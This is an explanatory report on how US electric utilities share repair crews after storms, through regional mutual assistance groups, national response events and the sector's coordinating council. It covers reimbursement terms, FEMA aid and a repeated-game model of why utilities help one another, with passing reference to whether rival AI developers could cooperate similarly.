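# Electricity Mutual Assistance and the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council: How They Work and Whether Rival AI Developers Could Copy Them

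## What are mutual assistance and the coordinating council, and why do they exist?

Under mutual assistance, also called mutual aid, electric utilities voluntarily lend each other repair crews, equipment and expertise in an emergency, and the borrower repays the cost. Utilities in the United States routinely use it to rebuild power networks after large storms. A separate body, the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (ESCC), brings utility chief executives together with federal officials to deal with national disasters and threats to the grid. Both depend largely on cooperation that no law compels, so they are natural examples to study when considering whether rival AI developers could help one another in a crisis.

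### An ice storm in Nashville

Nashville, Tennessee, needed such help in January 2026. From the evening of the 24th through the next day, freezing rain coated the city in ice up to three-quarters of an inch thick. Trees snapped and brought down power lines, according to Axios' *Nearly half of Nashville without power during ice storm* (2026). More than half an inch of ice can add over 300 pounds to a span of line, according to PA Consulting's *Winter Storm Fern After Action Review* (2026), which examined how the city-owned utility, Nashville Electric Service (NES), handled the storm. At the peak of the outage, 231,749 homes and businesses had no power, 49% of those NES serves.

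The full extent of the damage took days to become clear. Williamson Source's *NES Power Outages Update for Jan. 26, 2026* (2026) reported that NES had counted at least 97 broken poles on the first morning after the storm. A week later, NES put the number above 700 in a fact sheet for residents, and NewsChannel 5, a local television station, later reported nearly 800 broken poles and more than $100 million in damage. The count rose partly because counting improved and partly because iced trees kept falling, occasionally onto lines that crews had just repaired.

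NES started with 120 of its own lineworkers and 40 contractors in the field, working shifts of 14 to 16 hours, according to the newspaper Nashville Scene. PA Consulting calculates the days a restoration takes by dividing the hours of labour needed to repair the damage by the number of crews times the productive hours each crew works in a day. NES finished in 12 days, by which time its force had grown to about 1,900 lineworkers. If it averaged a third of that peak over the 12 days, which is a deliberately cautious guess, the job took about 7,600 worker-days. The original 160 people would have needed about 47 days to do it alone.

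Nashville's storm was small compared with a major hurricane. After Hurricane Ida struck in 2021, Entergy (2021), the investor-owned utility for much of Louisiana, counted 30,679 poles and 36,469 spans of wire damaged or destroyed in Louisiana and Mississippi. That was roughly forty times as many poles as in Nashville. Nearly 27,000 restoration workers came from 41 states, according to the utility's *Hurricane Ida's Wrath*.

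### Why no utility keeps enough crews for its worst day

In principle, a utility could employ enough lineworkers for its worst day. For Nashville, that would have meant about 1,740 more than the 160 it started with. If each cost $150,000 a year in wages, benefits, training and a share of a truck (an assumed round figure), the total would be $261 million a year. NES took in $1.49 billion from 463,455 customers in 2024, according to APPA's *2026 Public Power Statistical Report* (2026), so the extra workers would cost more than a sixth of its revenue, or about $560 per customer per year.

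Suppose NES instead borrows the same 1,740 people for 12 days and pays four times the daily cost of an employee, to cover overtime, travel and hotels. At 250 working days a year, an employee costs $600 a day, so a borrowed worker costs $2,400 a day and outside labour for the whole storm costs about $50 million. The standing force would be cheaper only if Nashville had more than five such storms every year. PA Consulting's table of the utility's major storms since 1951 lists only three that cut power to 150,000 customers or more.

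This calculation is rough because it leaves out the work extra lineworkers could do between storms, such as replacing old poles, and what households lose in a week without heat. Neither point comes close to justifying a workforce more than ten times the normal size, but both matter when judging whether the normal size is right. NewsChannel 5 reported that the employees' union argued at a board meeting after the storm that the number of lineworkers had not kept up with the city's growth.

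Borrowing crews works only when crews are free. NES called its two regular contractors on 22 January, two days before the ice, but both had already committed their spare crews to other utilities. It made its large requests only after the storm had arrived, and the main waves of outside workers began work on 31 January and 2 February. PA Consulting modelled the effect of 600 extra workers and found that they would have brought the city to 95% restoration about three days sooner if they had arrived on the third day, but only 1.3 days sooner if they had arrived on the fifth. PA Consulting assumed those workers were available, but crews sent to Nashville that week might well have been needed elsewhere.

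Calling early costs money too, since a utility can end up paying crews to wait in hotels for a storm that misses. A neighbouring utility, Middle Tennessee Electric, scaled up quickly through mutual aid agreements. It had four or five hundred people at work on about 26,000 outages, as NewsChannel 5's *Middle Tennessee Electric restores power after challenging ice storm* reported, or one person for every 60 or so. NES had one for every 360 on the first day. (The neighbour's damage was far lighter, which flatters the comparison.)

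### Three kinds of owner

The federal Energy Information Administration sorts utilities into three ownership types (*Investor-owned utilities served 72% of U.S. electricity customers in 2017*, 2019). Investor-owned utilities belong to shareholders and run for profit. Public power utilities, such as NES, belong to a city or another public body. Electric cooperatives belong to the customers they serve. Each type has its own national trade association.

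| Ownership type | Trade association | Utilities | Customers | Share of US customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor-owned | Edison Electric Institute (EEI) | 174 | 112.5 million | 66.2% |
| Public power | American Public Power Association (APPA) | 1,998 | 25.5 million | 15.0% |
| Cooperative | National Rural Electric Cooperative Association (NRECA) | 859 | 22.5 million | 13.2% |

These are APPA's figures for 2024. Most of the remaining customers buy from power marketers, companies that sell electricity over other firms' wires. NRECA's membership does not exactly match the cooperative count. Its *Electric Co-op Fact Sheet* lists 832 members that distribute power, including a few public power districts, and 63 that generate and transmit it.

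The average investor-owned utility has about 646,000 customers, while the average public power utility has fewer than 13,000. Only 30 public power utilities serve more than 100,000 customers, and 914 serve between 11 and 2,000. A utility that small probably employs only a few lineworkers, so it may need outside help after a storm that a large company would handle with its own staff.

A utility's ownership also affects whom it asks for that help. EEI's programme is a partnership of investor-owned companies. NES instead asked two associations of public power utilities in its region, and PA Consulting advised it to build closer ties with investor-owned utilities and their contractors so that it would have more sources of help next time.

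### Neighbours that seldom compete

Most utilities that own wires have an exclusive right to serve their area. A second set of poles would add cost for little gain, so states and cities give one company the territory and supervise it in return. The supervisor depends on who owns the utility. APPA describes public power utilities as accountable to their community, cooperatives to their members and investor-owned utilities to their shareholders. A state commission normally regulates the rates and service of investor-owned utilities, but commissions have less authority over the other two types. In Iowa, for example, the state commission has only limited authority over cooperatives and municipal utilities, covering service, safety and engineering, according to IUC's *Authority over Iowa electric utilities*. In Nashville, the utility's own board approved the independent review of the storm response.

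Some states let companies compete to sell electricity to customers. APPA counts about 17.5 million customers of investor-owned utilities who buy their energy from another supplier. The local utility still delivers that energy over its wires and repairs the poles.

A utility that sends crews to another state is therefore helping a firm that could not take its customers. Utilities do compete for wholesale power sales, new factories and, as NES found, storm contractors. But they compete far less directly than the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which sell similar products to the same customers, and any lesson from electricity has to take that difference into account.

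### A network that moves crews and a council that talks to government

Mutual assistance and the coordinating council do different jobs. Mutual assistance is a set of networks for moving people and trucks. EEI's *Mutual Assistance* (2026) describes companies "borrowing" restoration workers from unaffected areas through six regional groups. These workers include the lending company's employees and contractors, and they bring specialized equipment. For the largest outages, investor-owned utilities coordinate nationally in what they call a National Response Event.

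EEI calls the ESCC the principal liaison between the federal government and the power industry on national-level disasters and threats to critical infrastructure. During a major incident, EEI works through the council to coordinate with the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Council so that government and industry efforts do not conflict. A city that needs lineworkers to repair broken poles gets them from the mutual assistance networks or hires them on the market, rather than getting them from the council.

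In the Nashville storm, at least, most of the outside help was hired under commercial contracts. PA Consulting broke down the workforce at its peak of about 3,300 people, including tree crews, engineers and support staff as well as lineworkers. Contractors made up 60%, or roughly 2,000 people, and half of them came from firms that already worked on the NES system. Mutual assistance from other utilities supplied 15%, or roughly 500 people. NES's own staff made up another 15%, and the remaining 10% came from the National Guard, state and city transport departments, retired employees and similar sources.

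### Who decides who helps

In industry-led coordination, firms decide among themselves who helps whom, and government supports them. Government-directed mobilization instead has a public authority decide what firms must supply or do, through orders, contracts or mission assignments (the federal term for tasking an agency with disaster work).

Real responses mix the two. NES chose which contractors and utilities to call, and they decided whether and when to come. The state's emergency management agency coordinated the National Guard's deployment. Guard members and staff of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, reached Nashville on 26 January, five days before the first large wave of outside crews. They moved materials and cleared debris, and the transport departments opened roads so that line crews could get through. These agencies supported an effort that NES ran,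 and PA Consulting's account mentions no public authority ordering another utility to send lineworkers.

Several bodies have some part in emergencies on the grid:

- The Department of Energy (DOE) is the lead federal agency for working with the energy industry on risks to its systems, and it can order power plants to run in an emergency.
- The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinates the federal response to disasters and reimburses some of the repair costs of public power utilities and cooperatives.
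- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps the operators of critical infrastructure guard against cyber and physical attack.
- The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, and it approves the mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid.
- The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body, writes those standards and enforces them under FERC's oversight.
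- State utility commissions set the rates of investor-owned utilities and decide how much of a storm's cost the companies may recover from customers.

In ordinary storm repair, the utilities themselves, rather than any of these bodies, assign one utility's crews to another. When Ameren, a utility in Missouri and Illinois, sent crews south after Hurricane Ida, its chief executive, Warner Baxter, explained that Ameren's own customers "have benefited many times from mutual assistance", according to Daily Record's *Entergy begins mammoth task of restoring power in Louisiana, Mississippi*. A press statement is weak evidence of motive, but this motive is plausible because a firm that expects to need help again has a reason to give it.

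Other explanations fit the same facts. The borrower pays, and the lender risks no market share. Lenders may also send crews only when they can spare them. According to PA Consulting, NES ended up taking crews as other utilities released them. The lesson for AI developers depends on which explanation matters most, because they may meet some of these conditions and clearly fail others. The electricity record is useful to them only so far as it shows when firms help one another without being ordered to.

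## How do repair crews get from one utility to another?

A repair crew's trip usually begins with a conference call between utilities, often before the storm arrives. Regional Mutual Assistance Groups (RMAGs), whose members are mainly investor-owned utilities, organize these calls and match requests for crews with offers. The steps below apply one RMAG's rules, from Southeastern Electric Exchange's *2016 Mutual Assistance Procedures and Guidelines* (2016), to an imagined hurricane a few days from the coast. The Exchange reviews its rules every year, and other regions have their own, so details may differ.

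### Forecast, request and conference call

A utility that expects damage starts by estimating how much of its network it will lose, when, and how many workers it will need. If it expects to need more help than its immediate neighbours can give, it asks the Exchange to hold a call. It must also be ready to commit to the crews it obtains and to pay for them, a condition the Exchange added in 2015. This probably discourages utilities from reserving crews just in case.

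In a small event, a utility that expects a short repair can phone its neighbours directly, but only after checking with the Exchange that no other member is affected or asking for help.

Every member names three people who may take part in the calls, and the Exchange updates the contact list at least every three months. If a utility requests help at night, it phones the Exchange's executive director at home. The director usually runs the call as well. The requesting utility presents its forecast, its damage estimate and the number of workers it wants, and any other threatened member does the same. The director then asks each unaffected member in turn for the number of people it could send and the earliest date they could leave.

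Those members bring figures for four kinds of worker: crews for local distribution lines, crews for high-voltage transmission lines, tree crews, and damage assessors. For other skills, such as IT or safety, they usually get 24 hours to look. Only employees of member companies may join the call, and they keep what they hear confidential, apart from general information about deployments.

Members may not send employees or contractors until a requesting utility has confirmed that it wants them. They also cannot commit crews while their own territory faces a significant threat, so a hurricane with an uncertain track can make crews in several states unavailable until the forecast narrows.

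If several utilities have asked for help, they hold another call to divide the available workers. The Exchange's coordinator chairs the call, but the requesting utilities must agree on the division themselves. Each then arranges the dispatch directly with the utilities sending it crews.

### On the road and at work

Before its crews leave, the responding utility sends the requesting utility an information sheet and, if asked, a list of names. The requesting utility names a contact person and asks state transport officials for emergency exemptions for the trucks. Utilities along the route also help with exemptions and can offer staging areas where convoys stop. The requesting utility normally supplies the repair materials, so crews load extra stock only if that utility wants it.

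If the storm shifts, the utilities involved may redirect crews that are already driving or waiting at a staging area, and the new host takes over the cost from that point.

When visiting crews arrive, the host utility gives them any safety training they need and an overview of its equipment, according to the Edison Electric Institute's *Understanding the Electric Power Industry's Response and Restoration Process* (January 2026). In the Southeast, visiting crews follow their own employer's safety rules, including its method of grounding a line (connecting it to earth so that it cannot shock anyone if power returns unexpectedly). The host decides which lines are live, and crews use the host's tags to mark lines that must stay off. The host's procedures for switching lines on and off must not require visitors to break their own safety rules.

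The requesting utility also sets the working hours and, where needed, provides a guide with a radio or phone. It generally arranges food, beds and fuel. According to EEI, utilities usually restore power plants first, then transmission lines, substations, and emergency services such as hospitals and fire stations. They then make the repairs that return power to the most customers in the least time. Individual homes come last, so a visiting crew may spend its first days working elsewhere.

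Workers generally stay no more than 14 days, including travel. If the job takes longer, the responding utility usually sends replacements instead of giving the first group several days off.

### Release, transfer and recall

When the work winds down, the requesting utility tries to give each responding utility 24 hours' notice before releasing its crews. If the storm has hit several members, each of them also sends the Exchange a release schedule 48 hours ahead, listing how many workers of each kind will become free and when, so that the others can plan around them.

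Transfers matter most when a second disaster follows the first, or when a hurricane makes landfall twice. The utility that got help first is not allowed to keep crews just for maintenance, street lighting or clean-up. It also has to give realistic release dates, or the next utility might send for crews that are days away. The affected utilities negotiate over who gets the released workers, and the new host asks the workers' employers whether they will let the same crews take a second job or send a fresh group. After Tropical Storm Isaias in August 2020, for example, the New York utility NYSEG began releasing surplus crews to other affected utilities as it neared full restoration in its Brewster division.

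A responding utility can also take its crews back early. If the hurricane turns inland toward a utility that has already sent 300 people to the coast, that utility alone decides whether to recall them, including any contractors. The host still pays for their trip home.

EEI's members record requests and offers in a web-based tool called RAMP-UP (Resource Allocation Management Program for Utility Personnel). According to its manual, ARCOS's *RAMP UP User Documentation*, released workers go back into the pool for others to use, but recalled workers do not. A recall also raises the host's open request by the number of workers it lost, so the host in the example would have to look for another 300 people in a pool that has not grown.

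This makes borrowed help less dependable when a storm is spreading. But a utility that could not get its crews back would probably lend fewer, or wait until it was sure the storm had passed.

### Regional groups and national events

Older documents list more RMAGs than the six that EEI counts today. *Update on the Industry's Partnership with Government on Power Restoration and Resiliency* (Owens 2014), a presentation by an EEI vice president, lists nine: the Southeastern Electric Exchange, groups for Texas, the West, the Midwest, the Great Lakes and Wisconsin, and three in the Northeast and Mid-Atlantic. The last three had already merged in September 2013, leaving seven groups. The merged North Atlantic group began with 21 companies in 13 states, the District of Columbia and four Canadian provinces. EEI had concluded that the small groups had to coordinate with one another too often and that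 a larger group could meet more of its needs from its own members.

Membership is voluntary, and members commit to send help "when possible". A company may belong to more than one RMAG, but it has only one home group. The groups also plan for the risk that a region lends too many crews and is left short if something unexpected happens there.

For the largest disasters, investor-owned utilities can declare a National Response Event (NRE). The board of the Edison Electric Institute (EEI) approved this framework in September 2013, after Superstorm Sandy had affected or involved every RMAG. Under the criteria in EEI's *Historic Storms, Historic Responses* (2018), an event qualified if it had hit, or was expected to hit, two or more RMAGs that could not meet the need themselves, or if several events at once left RMAGs competing for crews.

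The framework gained its two levels in 2019, according to Entergy's chief executive, Leo Denault, in Electric Perspectives' *Maintaining a Flexible and Effective Mutual Assistance System*. Level 1 gives extra support when an event affects a single region, and the RMAGs still allocate crews. Level 2 applies when an event affects several regions, and crews are allocated nationally.

Utility executives decide when to use the framework, and industry representatives divide the crews. The National Response Executive Committee (NREC), a group of senior people from member companies in all regions, oversees the framework and declares a Level 1 event. It had more than 30 members when Alabama Power hosted a meeting, according to *Utility industry leaders gather in Birmingham to plan for severe weather response*, an article on the utility-owned site Alabama News Center. For a national allocation, the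 committee activates the National Mutual Assistance Resource Team (NMART), which weighs the requests and assigns crews in coordination with the RMAGs. According to the Edison Electric Institute (EEI) guide to emergency response programmes, the team consists of the officers of EEI's mutual assistance committee and one representative from each RMAG.

A national allocation takes some control away from the regions. Utilities honour existing commitments, but all other available crews go into one pool "without regard to RMAG affiliation", as Owens put it. The team first matches crews to a region and then to a utility within it. Members of the Southeastern Electric Exchange have accepted that their crews may go to another region even while the Southeast is still making repairs.

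Each company still decides how many workers to offer. In RAMP-UP, it can list crews as on hold, with a reason and an expected release date, and it can recall crews even after a match. The national team therefore allocates the crews that utilities volunteer and cannot use the tool to requisition the rest.

### Dividing too few crews

Suppose Utility A needs 1,000 line workers, Utility B needs 600, and responding utilities can offer only 1,200. Under a first-come, first-served rule, if A asks first, it gets all 1,000 and B gets the remaining 200. If they share the workers in proportion to need, each gets 1,200 ÷ 1,600, or 75%, of what it asked for. The third row of the table shows a mixed case, in which A had already secured 900 of the 1,200 workers before sharing began.

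| Illustrative rule | Utility A (needs 1,000) | Utility B (needs 600) |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 1,000 (100%) | 200 (33%) |
| In proportion to need | 750 (75%) | 450 (75%) |
| In proportion to need, but A already holds 900 | 900 (90%) | 300 (50%) |

Assigning crews first come, first served lets them leave at once and gives utilities a reason to plan early. It works badly when the utility that calls second has worse damage or had a less certain forecast.

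The national framework is closer to proportional sharing. RAMP-UP calculates an "equitable share" for each requesting utility and subtracts the outside workers it already has. In the mixed case, A's share would be 750, so A holds 150 too many. A keeps them but gets no new workers, and B gets the remaining 300 instead of its full share of 450. ARCOS does not print the full formula, so this row is a reconstruction from the rules in its manual. Proportional sharing therefore corrects an early lead only if enough workers are still uncommitted.

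Once the storm has struck, the calculation uses the number of customers without power and the number of "cases of trouble" that each utility reports, in addition to the size of the request. The factor for customer outages is 0.6 by default, and users can rerun the calculation with other values. The tool works out a separate share for each type of worker, so a surplus of tree crews does not offset a shortage of line workers.

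Outage figures probably also discourage utilities from exaggerating their requests. Under a purely proportional rule, Utility B could ask for 1,000 workers when it needed 600. The 1,200 workers would then be split evenly, and B would get all 600 it needed while A got 60% of its need. If outages count too, B gains less by exaggerating its request alone. Calculations made before the storm lack this check because there are no outages to count yet.

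People make the final matches. The software shows each utility's share beside the offers, and an authorized user enters how many workers go where. In the Southeast, the requesting utilities agree on the split themselves, considering factors that a simple ratio leaves out: the percentage of its system each expects to lose, how long its customers will have been without power, who will be hit first, how far crews must travel, and whether a utility can get help from outside the group. For example, if 500 of the 1,200 workers were four hours from B and two days from A, it would make sense to fill B's share from those 500. The Southeastern Electric Exchange doesn't assign numerical weights to these factors, so the utilities have to negotiate much of the split.

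Allocating crews by formula does not end the shortage of crews and trucks. "We can't make more people or trucks," Wally Mealiea, EEI's director of preparedness and recovery policy, told Alabama News Center.

### The public power and cooperative networks

The NRE framework covers EEI's members. Public power utilities have a separate network, and more than 2,000 organizations have signed its national agreement, according to the American Public Power Association's (APPA) *Public Power Mutual Aid Playbook* (2024). Each utility in the network has its own coordinator, each state has one or more, and an APPA employee acts as national coordinator.

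A request moves up these tiers only as far as needed. A utility facing an isolated outage relies on its own workers, contractors and local help. If it needs more, the state coordinator looks for crews at unaffected utilities in the same state. In a regional event, coordinators in several states work together and, if they cannot meet the need, ask the national coordinator to start national calls. *Coordination Meetings & Agendas* (2024), from the American Public Power Association (APPA), describes these calls as typically daily until all needs are met or the event no longer requires them. APPA can also raise the level early, for example to match the federal government's posture.

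State coordinators help small utilities combine their workers into a group big enough to travel and work as a unit. Large companies seldom need this help.

To take part, a utility has to sign the agreement before a mobilization begins, but signing does not oblige it to send anyone. Under the American Public Power Association's *National Mutual Aid Agreement* (2024), a utility may decline if its management decides that it cannot help. Investor-owned companies keep much the same freedom.

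Electric cooperatives also have their own mutual aid programme. They built their lines to federal standards, so a crew from one cooperative can usually work on another's system without learning an unfamiliar design. In the early 1990s, NRECA, APPA and their members drew up a mutual assistance agreement in coordination with FEMA, which gave cooperatives and publicly owned utilities a common basis for helping each other.

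The three networks are separate but connect in several places. Some public power utilities and cooperatives take part in an RMAG alongside investor-owned companies, and RAMP-UP has a membership category for those that have signed EEI's agreement. During regional and national events, APPA's coordinator works with the other trade associations and the Department of Energy through the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council. EEI slides from 2018 also describe daily calls in which EEI, APPA, NRECA and the department share information.

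These calls can show that one network has spare crews while another is short. A utility that wants those crews must still get them through a membership, an agreement or a direct request.

### Contractors and Canadian crews

Many of the people who arrive in utility convoys work for contractors. Utilities hire these firms year-round to build lines and trim trees, and can release them along with their own employees when a storm hits elsewhere. EEI includes contractors in its national pool and often doesn't separate them from utility employees in its storm totals. For example, it counts more than 46,000 "electric company restoration workers and contractors" for Hurricane Katrina. Contractors were the majority in Nashville, but that was one city-owned utility in one storm, and the share elsewhere could be quite different.

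The network has less control over contractors than over utility employees. In the Southeast, when a responding utility's contractors are matched to a request, that utility encourages the contractors to go and gives their contact details to the requesting utility, which then contacts them directly. A contractor that has a better offer or has promised its crews elsewhere can presumably decline.

Utilities can reduce that risk by paying in advance for a claim on crews. After Isaias, the New York Public Service Commission (2020), the state's regulator, found that the affected utilities had too few crews in place before the storm or had relied too heavily on mutual aid that could not arrive soon enough. The storm covered such a large area that many utilities that might have lent crews were busy. The commission told the companies to add crews immediately, through retainer contracts with private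 contractors or by other means. A retainer helps one utility get crews sooner, but it does not by itself add workers to the region if every utility signs the same few firms.

Canadian utilities add workers from outside the US labour pool, and some are full members of an RMAG. Two Ontario utilities, Hydro Ottawa and PowerStream, joined the North Atlantic group, according to electricalindustry.ca's *Hydro Ottawa, Powerstream Join North Atlantic Mutual Assistance Group*. Canadian crews helped after Sandy in 2012 and Hurricane Irma in 2017, and after Isaias workers came from more than 33 states, the District of Columbia and Canada, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Tropical Storm Isaias* (2020).

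A convoy from Ontario has to clear customs. After Hurricane Sandy, the industry negotiated a standard border procedure with the Department of Homeland Security and the Canada Border Services Agency to shorten the wait. Utilities could not have done this without government, but they still decided which crews crossed and where they went.

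## Who pays, and why do utilities send help?

The requesting utility pays nearly all the costs of the crews it borrows. It recovers most of the money from its own customers or, if it is publicly or cooperatively owned, partly from the federal government. The lending utility recovers its costs but makes little or no profit. Repayment makes helping cheap, but it doesn't explain why a utility would accept drawbacks that repayment doesn't cover, such as slower repairs at home while its crews are away.

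### What each side agrees to

The standard form for investor-owned utilities is the Edison Electric Institute's *Mutual Assistance Agreement*. Public power utilities and cooperatives share a one-page form, the American Public Power Association's *Mutual Aid Agreement* (2024). Some states have longer ones, such as the Municipal Electric Systems of Oklahoma's *Mutual Aid Agreement* (2022).

| Term | Investor-owned form | Oklahoma municipal form | One-page form |
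|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to send help | None | None | None |
| Paid period starts | When the lender first spends money on the request | When crews depart | Not defined |
| Paid period ends | After return, rest and restocking | When crews return | Not defined |
| Who directs the crews | Host instructs the lender's supervisors | Lender's supervisors, on the host's suggestions | Not covered |
| Injury and damage claims | Host, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Each utility bears its own risk | Not covered |
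| Early recall | Lender alone decides | Not covered | Not covered |
| Payment | Within 60 days of the final invoice | Within 15 days of the bill, then 12% yearly interest | Invoice within 90 days of return, no payment deadline |

Suppose a host utility asks another utility on Monday to get 100 people ready, and they leave on Wednesday. Under the investor-owned form, the host pays for the preparation, even while the crews wait at their own depot for instructions. It keeps paying until they are home, and also pays for the rest time that federal transport rules require afterward and the time to clean and restock the trucks. Under the Oklahoma form, the lending utility pays for the two days before departure.

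The investor-owned form covers wages, benefits, insurance, travel, materials, damaged equipment and a share of the lender's administrative costs. The lender bills trucks at its internal rates, and the form has no line for profit. Oklahoma's form reimburses materials slightly more generously, at replacement cost plus 10%.

The agreements differ most on who pays for accidents. If a visiting crew carelessly drops a pole on a house, an investor-owned host must pay the claim and defend any lawsuit. It must also reimburse the crew's employer for workers' compensation if a visiting lineworker gets hurt. An Oklahoma town that lends crews carries those risks itself, and the Oklahoma form advises it to get a letter from its insurer confirming continued coverage. The one-page form doesn't specify who pays, so two utilities that have signed nothing else would presumably have to rely on state law.

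Public power utilities can set more detailed reimbursement terms by adopting the American Public Power Association's *Mutual Aid Agreement Guiding Principles for Reimbursement and Documentation Matters* (2024), which leave some small costs with the lender. The host pays to repair a truck that breaks down on the job and cannot be driven home, but the lender pays if only the bucket lift fails and the truck still runs. The lender also pays for swapping crews more often than every two weeks and for minibar purchases. Hotel rooms are double occupancy. The host does not pay for a crew's drive to a second utility.

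Under any of the forms, a lender mainly gives up the use of its workers at home. In a quiet week it loses little by lending crews, because it can postpone routine maintenance and is reimbursed for the full wages it would have paid anyway, plus some overhead. In a busy week, the same loan could leave its own customers waiting much longer for repairs after a local storm.

### A $1.2 billion storm bill

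Florida Power & Light (FPL), an investor-owned utility, repaired damage from Hurricanes Debby, Helene and Milton in 2024. The state regulator, the Florida Public Service Commission, accepted a total cost of $1.176 billion in its *Order Approving Florida Power & Light Company's Storm Restoration Costs* (2026).

| Cost | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors, including crews from other utilities | 624.8 | 53% |
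| Tree and line clearing | 202.0 | 17% |
| Logistics, such as beds, meals and staging sites | 182.4 | 16% |
| FPL's own regular and overtime pay | 63.8 | 5% |
| Materials | 56.1 | 5% |
| Vehicles and fuel | 32.4 | 3% |
| Other | 14.7 | 1% |

FPL could not charge all of this to customers as a storm cost. The commission removed $131.1 million of lasting investment, such as new poles, which the company adds to its assets and normally recovers over many years. It also removed $10.7 million that FPL would have spent in those months without a storm, because ordinary rates already cover it. That left customers owing $1.125 billion, made up of $1.030 billion for the storms and $95.1 million for interest and for refilling the storm reserve, a fund that a utility keeps for such repairs. On these figures, shareholders bore little or none of the cost.

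Customers had already paid $1.205 billion through a temporary charge on their bills throughout 2025, about $80 million more than the final sum. FPL had based the charge on early estimates, and the commission had allowed it on condition that any excess could go back to customers with interest, according to WGCU News (2026). The estimate for Debby fell from $113.5 million to $88.3 million, while the estimate for Helene rose from $157.8 million to $167.6 million. The commission's July 2026 order was preliminary and would become final unless someone affected asked for a hearing.

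The review of spending relied partly on FPL's word. The accounting firm Deloitte audited only Milton's costs, and the commission accepted the costs of the other two storms after FPL confirmed that it had handled their invoices in the same way.

Duke Energy Florida, which repaired damage from the same hurricanes, also collected too much from customers. Under the Florida Public Service Commission's *Order Approving Duke Energy Florida, LLC's Petition* (2026), the company was to return $90.5 million through lower fuel charges. A household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $6 less each month from June to September 2026.

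A utility can also spread the cost by selling bonds, which customers repay through a charge on their bills. Duke Energy sold bonds to cover its costs from Helene in South Carolina, where the charge is $4.58 a month for a typical household. The company estimates that the bonds' low interest will save customers more than $140 million compared with the usual method. Customers pay under all these methods, but the timing and the amount of interest differ.

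### When FEMA pays part

Public power utilities and cooperatives have another source of money, which is not open to investor-owned utilities. Under FEMA's Public Assistance programme, the federal government pays at least 75% of eligible costs after the President declares a disaster and authorizes the aid. Only governments and certain non-profit bodies can apply, according to NRECA's *Federal Disaster Declarations and FEMA Public Assistance Overview* (2024).

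If a public power utility spent $50 million on outside crews and all of it qualified, the federal government would pay at least $37.5 million, and the state and the utility would cover the rest. After very large disasters, the President often raises the federal share of emergency work to 100% for a limited time.

Smaller storms may not qualify for FEMA aid. FEMA generally expects at least $1 million in eligible damage and also considers damage per resident. In the 2024 fiscal year, the thresholds were $1.84 per resident statewide and $4.60 per resident in the county. A storm can therefore be ruinous for a rural cooperative but cause too little damage across the state for a declaration.

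FEMA's *Public Assistance Program and Policy Guide* (2025) sets out the rules for mutual aid in disasters declared from 6 January 2025, and says an update, version 5.1, will follow. FEMA pays the requesting utility, never the lending utility directly, although in a few states the state pays the lender and FEMA reimburses the state. Eligible costs include the visiting crews' regular pay, overtime and travel. FEMA does not cover time spent preparing to deploy, so a requesting utility that has agreed to pay for those hours must find the money elsewhere. FEMA also won't pay percentage mark-ups in cost-plus contracts, so an Oklahoma town might have to pay the extra 10% on materials itself.

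FEMA has relaxed its paperwork requirements. In 2024 the American Public Power Association told its members that FEMA required an agreement before it would consider paying for out-of-state crews. The 2025 guide lets utilities make a verbal agreement during the emergency and write it down afterwards. The terms should match their past practice, so a town that normally gets its neighbour's help free should not start paying just because FEMA will cover the bill.

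The utility has to spend the money before it can claim reimbursement from FEMA. LPPC, which represents large public power utilities, complains that long waits force its members to borrow and that customers pay the interest. NRECA reports that FEMA has been inconsistent about repaying such interest. A bill introduced in April 2025, the FEMA Loan Interest Payment Relief Act, would require FEMA to repay it, according to the American Public Power Association's *Disaster Recovery* (2026).

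### Why sending help can pay

Economists often study this kind of exchange as a repeated game, in which the same players meet every year and refusing help now can affect how others treat the refuser later. Let p be the chance that a utility needs help in a given year, and b the value of that help minus what the utility pays for it. Let q be the chance that others ask it for crews that year, and c the unreimbursed cost of sending them. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is how much a benefit next year is worth relative to the same benefit now.

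Assume that a single refusal means permanent exclusion from the network. A utility that sends crews today loses c, but it keeps a membership worth pb − qc in an average later year. The discounted value of all those years is d + d² + d³ and so on, times pb − qc. The series adds up to d/(1 − d), so sending pays when:

c ≤ d/(1 − d) × (pb − qc)

Suppose p = 0.2, q = 0.6, b = 20 and d = 0.9. These numbers are illustrative, and the unit could be a million dollars.

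- d/(1 − d) is 0.9/0.1 = 9, and pb is 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- The condition becomes c ≤ 9 × (4 − 0.6c), or c ≤ 36 − 5.4c.
- Adding 5.4c to both sides gives 6.4c ≤ 36, so c can be at most 5.625.

The utility would accept an unpaid cost of up to about 5.6 each time it sent crews, even though others ask for its help three times as often as it asks for theirs. For a utility in a calmer climate that needs help only once in 20 years (p = 0.05), the limit drops to about 1.4.

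The assumption about exclusion is the weak point, because none of the three forms sets a penalty for refusing. The agreement that the Utah Office of Energy Development brokered between the state's power companies in 2021 was also voluntary, according to the office's *Electricity Mutual Aid Agreement*.

The published rules for dividing crews also give no weight to past help. Under those rules, a company that refused to send crews last year could get the same share as one that sent 500 people.

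Utilities can still punish a refusal informally. Everyone on the Southeast's conference calls hears who refuses to send help, and can later turn down that company's own requests. But utilities often have good reasons to refuse, such as a storm approaching their own territory, and the others may find it hard to tell whether a company was unable to help or just unwilling.

The argument still works if a refusal only sometimes leads to exclusion. Let r be the probability that it does. This multiplies the right-hand side of the condition by r, because the utility risks only that fraction of its future benefits. With r = 0.1, the limit on c falls from 5.6 to about 2.3. With r = 0, a self-interested utility would send crews only if doing so cost it nothing.

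Reimbursement can make sending help worthwhile even when exclusion is unlikely. If repayment cuts the lender's unpaid cost to 1, the benefits at stake are 9 × (4 − 0.6), or 30.6, and any chance of exclusion above about 3% makes sending help worthwhile. Paying lenders at cost therefore makes the threat of exclusion much less necessary. It also makes motives hard to identify, since a utility that fears exclusion and one that merely has idle crews would behave the same way.

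The model leaves out storms that hit many members at once, when a utility needs help but the others have least to spare. Such storms lower b and make membership worth less than the calculation suggests. The model also leaves out pride, public pressure and the wishes of the lineworkers, many of whom earn overtime on these trips. According to the investor-owned form, experience "indicates that companies are willing" to help when they have people available. That is the industry's own account, but it fits the scale of the responses to Ida and other large storms.

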